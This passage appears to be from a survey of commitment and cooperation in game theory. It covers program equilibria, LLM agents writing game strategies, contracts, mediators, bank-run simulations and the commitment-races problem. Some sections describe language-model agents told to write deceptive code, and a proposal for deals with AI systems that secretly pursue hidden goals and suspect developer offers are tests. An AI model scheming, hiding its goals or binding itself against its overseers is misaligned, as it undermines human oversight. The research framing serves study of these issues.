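Full access to source code is an extreme assumption. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only probabilities for which program they face. A program cooperates if it puts enough probability on programs that it would cooperate with. The researchers call the required probability "caution", and measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the received probabilities remove.

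Duclaux and colleagues found sharp transparency thresholds for cooperation among eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. With caution at 0.8 and information about how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 48%. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, and every population reached full cooperation at 48%. The threshold fell to 14% with caution at 0.5 and rose to 100% when programs required certainty. These figures depend on the eight programs chosen and on how Duclaux and colleagues resolved the pairings they couldn't decide.

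They also proved a more general result. If each player can always change what its program will do without changing what the other side sees, the possible outcomes in pure strategies are exactly those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the players defect. For example, a player whose program is tested only on a fixed set of inputs can submit one that cooperates on those inputs and defects on the rest. Even a large amount of information about a program won't help unless it reveals a change in behaviour.

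### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people had to write all these programs by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. The researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0% correct when the researchers hid the strategies' names. When they replaced every name in the code with random text, it got 84.2%. The models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

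This shows that models could follow unfamiliar strategic code, but the task does not separate conditional from unconditional cooperation, the distinction that matters most for conditional commitment. A program that always cooperates and one that retaliates against defectors both count as cooperative, because each cooperates for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the agents saw each other's previous programs and wrote new ones, which then played ten rounds. The researchers instructed the agents to maximize their payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so using deception where it helped.

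Another model, GPT-4o, classified what the programs did. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. One deceptive agent's program for this game simulated its opponent's likely reply to each move before choosing.

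The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. GPT-4o judged that fewer than 10% of the later programs were unrelated to the opponent's previous one, so the agents were still adapting. They increasingly did this between stages, and wrote programs that responded to the opponent's moves during play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move.

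Programs of this kind don't need to read code, because each stage has ten rounds and they can punish a defection in the next round. That is impossible in the one-shot game that Tennenholtz's theory covers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can write competent strategies and respond to published code, but weak evidence that they would find a program equilibrium when trust can only come from reading the code.

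Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also estimated which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* goes further in making a program respond to its opponent's code. A language model repeatedly rewrites one player's program, using the other player's code, the scores from trial games and tests of whether the program runs properly. The method worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. The players in these tasks gain by working together, so the results don't show whether it would produce cooperation when each side is tempted to defect.

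## Trade under enforceable agreements

People who can't read each other's programs usually rely on an outside enforcer, such as a court, to make their deals hold. Suppose a client values a custom-built machine at 10, and a builder can make it for 6. At a price of 8, each would gain 2. But one of them has to go first, and without an enforcer the other can then break the deal. If the client pays in advance, the builder does best to keep the 8 and build nothing. If the builder delivers first, the client does best to keep the machine and pay nothing. Whoever would have to go first foresees this, so they make no deal.

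The first party can lose even if the second doesn't cheat outright. Suppose the builder keeps the machine until the client pays, but nobody else would buy it because it fits only this client's factory. Once the builder has spent the 6, the client can reopen the bargaining. If they then split the machine's value evenly, the builder gets 5 and loses 1 overall. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Reputation often limits it between people, but Wyse and colleagues point out that AI agents may have no stable reputation to lose, since anyone can start them and shut them down at will.

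Information is especially hard to sell because buyers want to inspect it before paying, and once they have seen it they have no reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox, and *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) illustrates it with an American spy who wants to sell the KGB a list of other American agents. The spy could safely show the list to a buyer who was bound to forget it unless they bought it. People can't prove that they have forgotten something, but an AI system might be able to if it ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. The system would inspect the list, decide whether to buy it, and erase it if it declined. The seller would still run some risk, because attackers have extracted secrets from such environments, for example by measuring how long operations take.

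### Payments that depend on actions

An enforcer can also change what the parties want to do by making one pay the other according to how they act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a player who defects gains 1 point and makes the other lose 2. Both players therefore benefit if one pays the other between 1 and 2 points to cooperate. Suppose each promises the other 1.5 for cooperating.

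| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel out.

*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) builds a general theory on the same two limits. The receiver accepts any payment that covers what it would gain by deviating, and the payer offers at most what it would lose from the deviation. A payer that doesn't know the receiver's payoffs can't tell which deviation is tempting, so the theory sets the upper limit at the payer's loss from the most harmful one.

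Payments can also produce outcomes that were impossible in the original game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a footnote.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays D** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Without a payment, Row plays D and gets 1, and Column gets nothing. If Column commits to paying Row 5 whenever Row plays U, Row gets 5 from U and 1 from D, so it plays U. Column plays L and keeps 5 of its 10 points. Both are better off, and Row gets five times the most it could earn without a payment. The commitment must be binding, because once Row has played U, Column would rather keep all 10 points.

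A smaller promise of 1.1 would also have persuaded Row to play U, and Column would have kept 8.9. An enforcer makes the trade possible but doesn't determine how the players divide the gains.

### When promises of payment backfire

Jackson and Wilkie (2000; final version 2005) showed in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* that rational players may not promise conditional payments without prompting, even though such payments work well. In their example, each of two people can pay 5 to contribute one unit of something they share. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3.

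| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player promised the other a payment of 2 for contributing, both contributing would be an equilibrium. But if Column has already made this promise, Row can do better than making the same promise in return. Row can instead promise Column 1.1 for every unit that *either* of them contributes. With both promises in force, the payoffs are as follows.

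| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

By promising to make a payment if it contributes, Row commits itself not to contribute. Column sees this and contributes alone, since that gives it 0.1 instead of nothing. Row gets 2.9 instead of 2.

If only one player could make promises in this game, that player could get almost 3 by contributing nothing and paying the other slightly more than 1 to contribute. Jackson and Wilkie proved that two players can settle on a definite set of promises and actions only if each gets at least what they could get as the sole promiser. That would take 6 points here, but the players can get at most 4 in total, so they choose their promises at random and the results are inefficient. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section barely meets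 this condition, since the leader who paid the follower to cooperate got almost 2.

Promises of payment can even spoil a game that had a good equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a lopsided version of Chicken.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

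The players' total payoff is highest if Row swerves and Column goes straight. But Row can promise to pay Column 20 if that happens. Swerving while Column goes straight would then leave Row with −19, which is worse than a crash, so Row goes straight whatever Column does. Column therefore swerves, which raises Row's payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers the total from 3 to 2. The promise works like the forfeit in Schelling's house bet, and Row never has to pay it.

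### Why both sides should have to accept

These tricks work because a player can change the game without the other's consent. Suppose instead that both contributors must sign a contract under which anyone who doesn't contribute pays 3 to anyone who does. A player who contributes then gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who doesn't gets 1 or 0. Neither can change the terms alone. If either refuses to sign, they play the original game, where both get 0, so both sign and contribute.

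Geffner and colleagues studied a rule under which players make promises separately, and any player can then void them all. Under this rule, the players can reach any outcome with the highest possible total payoff, as long as it makes everyone better off than some equilibrium of the original game. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) reports a similar result by Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva, in whose model players can propose punishments as well as rewards. In these results, the efficient outcome is one possible equilibrium among several, so the players may still disagree over how to divide the gains.

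In practice, few people can cancel a promise that someone else has bound themselves to keep. Geffner and colleagues therefore propose building up the promises in small steps. In their example, two players each get 0 if both choose A and −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second gets −3. With a single round of promises, the first player would offer the second only 1 for choosing B. Once the first had chosen B, the second could do no better by choosing A, but would end up with −2 instead of the 0 from both choosing A.

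Suppose neither player can promise more than 1 per round, and another round happens only if both agree. The first player promises 1 more in each of six rounds, then both choose B and end up with 4 and 3. If either deviates, they stop and choose A. A single round's promise is too small to change that fallback. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament, in which each side gives up a few weapons at a time so that neither is ever badly exposed.

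### Mediators

Players can also cooperate without payments if they have a mediator. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006; fuller version 2009) define a mediator as a reliable party that asks players for the right to act for them and follows a rule fixed in advance. It can't force anyone to take part. A navigation service is a rough example, since drivers can let it choose their routes or choose their own.

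In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating and at most 1 by staying out. If the other player stays out, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and both players earn more if both delegate than if both defect.

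This rule has the same effect as a pair of programs that cooperate only with their own copies, but the players only have to trust the mediator and don't need to read each other's code. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in larger groups, where a mediator can support agreements that hold even if several players consider leaving together. Unlike a contract with payments, a mediator can't give any player more than the original game allows.

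### Which arrangements work for language models

Researchers first tried these arrangements on agents that learn by trial and error. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let such agents agree to binding transfers of reward. They proved that every subgame perfect equilibrium is socially optimal if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the agents it served.

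Tewolde and colleagues were the first to compare several arrangements using the same language models. They tested six, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four social dilemmas:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- a three-player game of contributing to a common pool
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns
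- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price and the lower one takes business from the higher.

The researchers told every model to maximize its own points. With mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator's rule or a contract, and the players voted to choose one. Players could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract. With repetition, the same players met many times. With reputation, they met new partners and saw those partners' records. A fuller version also showed the records of the partners' earlier partners.

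The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | Not measured |
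| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without repetition, mediation or contracts, selection reduced cooperation because it drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often. Selection increased cooperation when any of these arrangements was in place. The models that cooperated when it benefited them did best, and as they spread, nearly all agents cooperated.

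The gap between contracts and mediation also disappeared. It had come largely from GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. After signing a good contract, a model only has to identify which action now earns more. The 80% and 70% figures are therefore better evidence of how easily weak models can use each arrangement than of which one is better for capable agents.

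The poor results for reputation are harder to explain. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support complete cooperation, although universal defection is still an equilibrium. Fuller records help in theory because players can tell a partner who cheated from one who was punishing a cheater, but the models did worse with them. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record.

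Contracts raised the total payoff but sometimes divided it very unevenly. In the common-pool game, where a player gets 1 if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone contributes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 0.85 and Qwen3-30B about 1.78. These figures are imprecise because each combination of models played only three times. The averages across all games are more reliable, but they come from very favourable conditions. The models saw the exact payoffs, could transfer points without loss, and had an enforcer that was free and never made mistakes.

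### When a promise needs no payment

Players in a social dilemma need a payment or punishment because cooperating is a sacrifice, but an enforceable promise may be enough to prevent a bank run, since each depositor is happy to stay as long as enough others do. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a sound bank with 15 depositors, all copies of the same model. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of runs. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, it failed in 26%.

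Fu and colleagues also let the bank pay depositors for a binding promise to stay. This improved results too, but less than the unpaid coalitions did. Across the three financial settings, about 30% of participants committed early with paid promises, compared with about 60% in coalitions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money, because the paid promises allowed no early exit and added to the bank's debts, while coalition members could leave with notice and see how much the others had committed. When lenders had to decide whether to renew a borrower's loans, though, unpaid agreements organized by the borrower worked better than coalitions.

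### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Wyse and colleagues tested promises in CT-Bench, a setting closer to the hold-up problem. Two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left. On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs two of the other's chips. On the remaining 40, only one player can finish alone.

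In the main version, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves instead of swapping chips on the spot, and they can break these promises. The six models broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. These figures include promises that a player had too few chips to keep, so some were broken because of bad planning rather than bad faith.

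The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before moving. In one kind of contract, a program recorded who would provide chips for which squares and transferred them automatically. A player who couldn't provide the chips they owed scored zero. With these contracts, the players' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Most of the gain went to the weaker player. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the other player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly. The stronger player could have demanded more in return for its help, but the contracts often gave both players the same number of squares. Contracts over final points were less equal. On 39% of these boards, only one player was to receive any points from the other, and a stronger player that made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

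Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract on boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished in 46% of games with an ordinary-language contract, 61% with no contract, and 79% with a program-enforced contract. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 2.6 of the 4 squares the players needed per game, so the players still had to trade for the rest. Those with an ordinary-language contract did so only half as often as those with a program-enforced one. When they turned down a trade, they usually explained that their contract already covered what they needed. An incomplete contract can therefore do harm if the parties treat it as complete.

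The results provide little evidence about partners who set out to cheat, because every model played only against a copy of itself. Each model except GPT-4.1 also played each board only once with each kind of contract. The program-enforced contracts suited a small board on which players could list every relevant move in advance. Ordinary-language contracts might do better where players can't list every relevant move, but CT-Bench doesn't test this.

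### Promises to AI systems

In all these experiments, the researchers enforced contracts equally for both sides. An AI system that deals with people lacks this protection because it can't own money or go to court, so someone who promises to pay for its work can take the work and not pay.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this is dangerous for people as well. They model humans and AI systems with conflicting goals as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would hardly change these incentives. Instead, they would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, as companies can. Each side could then profit from a long series of small trades, which it would lose by attacking. For example, an AI system that would gain 10 from an attack and 1 from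 each year of trade would prefer peace if it expected more than ten years of trade. The argument is weaker for a system so capable that people have little to offer it and courts have little power over it.

Other proposals don't depend on new laws. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals but is too weak to seize power. If it expects its developer to replace it soon, it may do better by revealing its goals, or by working honestly, in return for a later payment. But developers routinely test their models with invented situations, so the system has good reason to suspect that the offer is another test. Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) suggests that a company could mark its sincere statements with a special phrase and publicly promise never to use it in a lie.

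The main objection is that no one enforces the developer's promises. The developer controls what the system sees, so the system can't easily check whether an offer is real or whether earlier systems received their payments. The developer can also retrain or delete the system before the payment is due. A reputation for honesty would give the developer a reason to pay, but later systems would learn of that reputation mostly from data the developer had chosen.

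A developer could instead sign a contract with a human trustee, who could sue if the developer didn't pay. But the system would then have to trust the trustee. The developer might pay the trustee to drop the claim, just as the seller in Schelling's example could pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet.

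## Incompatible commitments and the race to commit first

In the game of Chicken from the first section, a driver who locks his steering wheel first gets 4. If both lock their wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash and each gets 0. The standard model of commitment avoids this problem by making one player the leader, but in most disputes nobody assigns the roles.

Schelling described how an ordinary sale can fail in the same way. Suppose a buyer and a seller know each other's limits, so that whoever makes the first firm offer gets nearly all the gain. They bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it. If the letters cross in the post, each man is bound to a price the other can't accept, and there is no sale. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, use this example to explain how two countries end up in a war that neither wanted.

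### Threats that end in agreement

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cases where the players can make threats. Each player first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. These threats fix the disagreement point, which is what the players get if bargaining fails. If the players can transfer payoffs freely, as with money, each then gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what an agreement adds.

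Suppose two players have 10 points to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each gets 5. Now suppose one of them can commit to carrying out the harm from the threat game if they fail to agree, which takes 1 point from the threatener and 6 from the target. The disagreement payoffs become −1 and −6, so an agreement is worth 17 points more than disagreement. Each player gets its disagreement payoff plus half of that gain, which gives the threatener 7.5 and the target 2.5. The threatener gains 2.5 points from being able to commit to the harm, even though it never carries it out.

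In this model, a player gains from making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. If both players can make the same threat, both do, because each gains 2.5 points from it whatever the other does. The disagreement payoffs are then −7 each, and the two threats cancel out, so each player again gets 5 points from an agreement. But a failure to agree would now leave each player 12 points worse off than an agreement, instead of 5.

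Nash modelled the bargaining as a pair of simultaneous demands. If the demands add up to no more than the total of 10, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise they carry out their threats. Any two demands that add up to exactly 10 can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least its disagreement payoff. If both disagreement payoffs are zero, it is also an equilibrium for both players to demand all 10, since neither could gain by asking for less. Nash singled out one efficient equilibrium by supposing that the players are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, later worked out another of his suggestions for choosing among the equilibria and reached the same solution. The players never clash in this theory, but only because it assumes they coordinate on an efficient equilibrium.

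### Why both sides try to commit

Schelling thought a clash was a real risk. The economist Vincent Crawford built the first formal model of this in 1982, and Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) gives a simpler version. Two players state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns what it would lose by backing down, which is either nothing or more than the whole prize. Each then decides whether to back down. Crawford showed that if the larger loss is unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. In Dutta's version, this is true whenever the probability of the larger loss is below one half.

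Suppose two players are dividing 10 points, and each has a one-in-five chance of being unable to back down. If both back down, they split the difference between their demands. If both ask for 5, each gets 5, but a player who asks for 6 instead averages 5.28. That player gets nothing in the 4% of cases where neither can back down, and otherwise gets 5, 5.5 or 6, depending on who backs down. The other player has the same incentive to ask for more. In one equilibrium both ask for 6, and each averages only 4.8.

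In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a stronger conclusion. They assumed that trying to commit has a small cost and that each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *q*. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Ellingsen and Miettinen found that both players try to commit, each to the largest demand that an uncommitted opponent would accept. With probability *q*², both attempts succeed and the players fail to agree.

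For example, suppose an attempt to commit lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds half the time. Two uncommitted players split the 10 points evenly, and an uncommitted player facing a committed one lets the committed player take all 10.

| | Column tries to commit | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row tries to commit** | 3.65, 3.65 | 7.4, 2.5 |
| **Row waits** | 2.5, 7.4 | 5, 5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trying to commit is better for each player whatever the other does, so both try, and they fail to agree a quarter of the time. In Chicken, a driver who swerves still gets 2, so he has something to lose by crashing. Here each player demands everything, so a player who gives way gets nothing, which is no better than disagreement, and neither has a reason to be careful.

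If attempts always succeeded, the game would be more like Chicken, because a player who expects the other to commit would get 0.1 more by waiting. One player might then commit and take everything. But in another equilibrium, each player commits 98% of the time, so they clash 96% of the time.

Baliga and Sjöström apply the same reasoning to territory. In the 1750s, the British and French governments sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to stake their claims. Local commanders acted in ways neither government had foreseen, their forces clashed, and neither side found it possible to back down. Baliga and Sjöström quote a historian who says that neither government had wanted to fight.

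In this model, such wars can become more likely as they become more destructive. Suppose two countries each hold half of a territory worth 10 and would be equally likely to win a war. An attempt to commit succeeds half the time. Each country's cost of attempting is known only to itself and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If a war would do 2 worth of damage to each country, an uncommitted country expects 3 from fighting, so a committed one can demand 7. Each country then tries to commit 40% of the time, and the chance of war is 4%. If the damage to each country would be 4, a committed country can demand 9. Each then tries two-thirds of the time, and the chance of war rises to 11%.

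The countries would do better to agree beforehand that neither will try to commit. Baliga and Sjöström follow Schelling in assuming that the countries can't make such an agreement, because moves such as occupying disputed land are already part of the bargaining.

### When a clash is less likely

Dutta objects that Ellingsen and Miettinen's fixed probability produces disagreement too easily. A player who demands more leaves less for its opponent, which gives the opponent more reason to stand firm, so a larger demand should be more likely to fail. Dutta models this by letting the cost of backing down take any value in a range and having both players learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. If both face the same cost, they always agree in equilibrium, because the player with the smaller demand tends to win and so neither wants to ask for more. If their costs are independent,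 they still always agree as long as high costs are likely enough.

Dutta's example is a 2011 dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side knew in advance how the public would react. Hazare turned out to have enormous support, which he would have lost by backing down, and the government gave way. The objection is convincing for politicians, because their audiences judge whether a demand was reasonable. It is less convincing for a program that deletes its own option to back down, because it can do so as easily after demanding 10 points as after demanding 6.

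Incompatible commitments also do less damage if they don't last. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments lapse at random. The players start with incompatible demands and agree when one player's commitment lapses, so they lose time but still reach a deal. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the agreement is.

The voting rule matters when there are more than two parties. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone must agree, but that every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. A likely reason is that a majority can leave out anyone who has committed to demanding too much.

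People in a laboratory avoided the clash almost entirely. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 students in Jena played 16 rounds of the Ultimatum Game from the first section, splitting 12 euros with a new partner each time. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, both could first commit, simultaneously and irrevocably, to the least they would take. In theory, the responder should commit to 10 euros and the proposer shouldn't commit, since he can see the responder's commitment before making an offer that just meets it.

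No responder committed to 10 euros, and the most common commitment was 6. Proposers also committed to an even split. In the later rounds nearly every pair agreed, whereas pairs in the version without commitments were still failing to agree. Responders asked for more than 6 euros less often than when only they could commit, which suggests that the risk of a clash made them more modest. But the students had an advantage that many bargainers lack, because an even split of 12 euros is easy for both sides to recognize.

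### The commitment races argument

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems might commit themselves too early and end up in disastrous conflicts. The argument concerns agents that choose their acts only by the expected consequences, the "bullies and cowards" of the section on blackmail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent of this kind gives way to any commitment it has learned about, if resisting would leave it worse off.
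2. So an agent that commits first can win concessions from others that learn of its commitment before making their own.
3. An agent that keeps learning about the others risks finding out what they have committed to, and then having to give way.
4. So each agent has a reason to commit before it has learned and thought enough to choose its commitments well.
5. Agents that commit in ignorance of one another may make incompatible commitments.
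6. If they can't undo these commitments, they may carry out threats that leave all of them worse off.

An agent commits "first" here if it commits before it learns what the other has done. Two agents can therefore both be first, even if one commits years before the other.

The agents don't have to be greedy either. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but have different ideas about what bullying is. Suppose they have 10 units of computing power to divide, and the second system can use at most 6. One standard of fairness, Nash's bargaining solution, makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, which gives each system 5. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each system the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the first gets 6.25 of a possible 10 and the second gets 3.75 of a possible 6. If the first system has committed to punishing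 anyone who offers it less than 6.25, and the second has done the same for offers below 5, they would need 11.25 units to avoid a fight.

Kokotajlo argues that even a clever agent might not see this coming, because the pressure to commit early acts on it before it has had time to become wise about such things. He also argues that AI systems may get into damaging fights over threats even though people seldom do, because people are bad at binding themselves. A friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it was lucky that she couldn't really commit to it. An AI system might be able to commit by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against, and care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many others as powerful as itself.

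Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. Premise 4 is the most doubtful step, since the agent also has a reason to keep thinking, namely to avoid a catastrophic mistake. The argument works only if the reason to commit early outweighs the reason to keep thinking for at least some powerful agents.

### Agents that can model each other

Suppose each driver in a game of Chicken can either lock his wheel at once or look at the other car first. A driver who looks will swerve if the other's wheel is locked. Suppose also that if both look, both swerve. Locking and looking then have the same payoffs as going straight and swerving, so being able to look doesn't remove the problem.

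A human driver can choose when to look at what the other driver is doing. An agent that is good at predicting others may find it harder to avoid learning their commitments, because it can work them out just by thinking about the other agents, even if it ignores their messages. Thinking longer about game theory should improve its own choice of commitments, but could also expose it to someone else's.

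If others can predict the agent, it can't bluff, and they can respond to a commitment without being told about it. This makes commitments more effective and increases the reward for making them early. An agent that can rewrite itself could also adopt a policy-based decision theory, which Kokotajlo compares to making a whole set of commitments at once.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Supporters of policy-based decision theories think that an agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn that the other driver has locked his wheel and still go straight, if going straight is part of the best policy. Since nothing it learns can force it to swerve, it doesn't have to hurry to commit.

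But the agent has to judge which policy is best by the beliefs it started with. Suppose it believes that a share *s* of drivers will adapt to whatever it does and that the rest have locked their wheels. If it always goes straight, it averages 4*s*. If it looks first and swerves for locked wheels, it gets 3 from the drivers who adapt and 2 from the others, which averages 2 + *s*. Going straight is better if *s* is above two-thirds. Two agents that both start out believing that 80% of drivers adapt will each expect 3.2 from going straight and 2.8 from looking first, so both will go straight and crash when they meet.

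Neither agent has made a mistake by the standard of its own theory. Looking at the other car wouldn't have helped, because each chose a policy of going straight whatever it saw. Each agent's commitment therefore depends on its starting beliefs rather than on what it observes. An agent could choose a policy that responds to some kinds of evidence, but it would have to decide in advance which kinds are safe to respond to.

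Greater intelligence doesn't help agents avoid incompatible commitments as reliably as it helps them with a fixed task. Improving helps a chess player beat opponents who haven't improved, but not an opponent who has improved just as much. Very intelligent agents might start with similar beliefs or find some way to coordinate, but agents that become better at coordinating may also become better at finding ways to take a little more than their share.

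### Commitments that can give way

An agent could instead build an exception into its commitment. A driver might commit to going straight unless the other driver has made a commitment with the same exception, in which case a coin toss decides who swerves. Two such drivers never crash, and each gets 3 on average.

A driver can still lock his wheel without any exception. If the others swerve for him, he gets 4, so every driver has a reason to leave the exception out. If they don't swerve, they crash. The exceptions also have to match, since one driver's might call for a coin toss and another's might give way to whoever committed first. In a complicated dispute, agents may not notice that two commitments are incompatible until it is too late to change them.

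The boomerang protocol is meant to give them that time. Agents register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, that records the order. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel its commitment. An agent can make its decision depend on what an earlier registrant decided but, under the basic rules, not on what a later one decided.

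Suppose Alice registers a commitment to go straight, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later because he hasn't seen hers. Alice then seals a decision to keep her commitment, and Bob seals a decision to cancel his if she keeps hers. When the system opens the decisions, Alice goes straight and gets 4, and Bob swerves and gets 2. The decisions have to be sealed because otherwise Alice and Bob would race to show each other that they had made up their minds.

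The protocol prevents this crash but still rewards Alice for being a second faster. Bob could also keep his commitment anyway, hoping that she will cancel hers or that later opponents will fear him. Alice could get around the seal by giving her decision to someone with a reputation for honesty, who could then tell Bob.

The protocol also works only if agents can't bind themselves more easily outside it. An agent that can commit by rewriting its own code can avoid the delay. Others could agree to penalize commitments made outside the system, but an agent that expects to win the race has little reason to join them. Agreement might be easier to get early, before anyone knows who would win.

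### Rejecting unfair demands some of the time

An agent can also make unfair demands unprofitable without always refusing them. Suppose 5 points out of 10 is fair, and the other side demands 6. If the agent accepts with probability 5/6, the demander averages 5, the same as it would have got by being fair. If the agent accepts any less often, the demander loses by asking for 6. At 80%, for example, the demander averages 4.8 and the agent averages 3.2, which is less than the 4 the agent would get by always accepting but more than the 0 it would get by always refusing. For a demand of 8, the agent has to accept with a probability below 5/8.

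This policy can't deter an opponent that has already committed to its demand, as DiGiovanni's objection in the section on blackmail implies. If that demand is 6, the agent loses 0.8 points on average by following the policy.

The policy also works less well if the two sides disagree about what is fair. Suppose the first of the two AI systems dividing 10 units of computing power demands 6.25 in good faith. The second thinks 5 is fair, so it must accept less than 80% of the time. If it accepts 79% of the time, the first system averages 4.94 and the second 2.96, and they waste about a fifth of what they could have shared. If the second system instead demands 5, the first thinks the second's fair share is only 3.75, so it accepts less than 75% of the time. Both systems are following the policy correctly, and each regards the other's refusals as unjust punishment. This is still far better than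 the all-out war that Kokotajlo describes, so the policy reduces the damage from such disagreements even though it doesn't prevent them.

### Committing without looking

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent agents have no reason to rush. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, so it can think about everything else for as long as it likes. Neither agent gains by making an extreme demand, since the other won't see it in time to give way. Each should choose a split that the other is likely to choose too.

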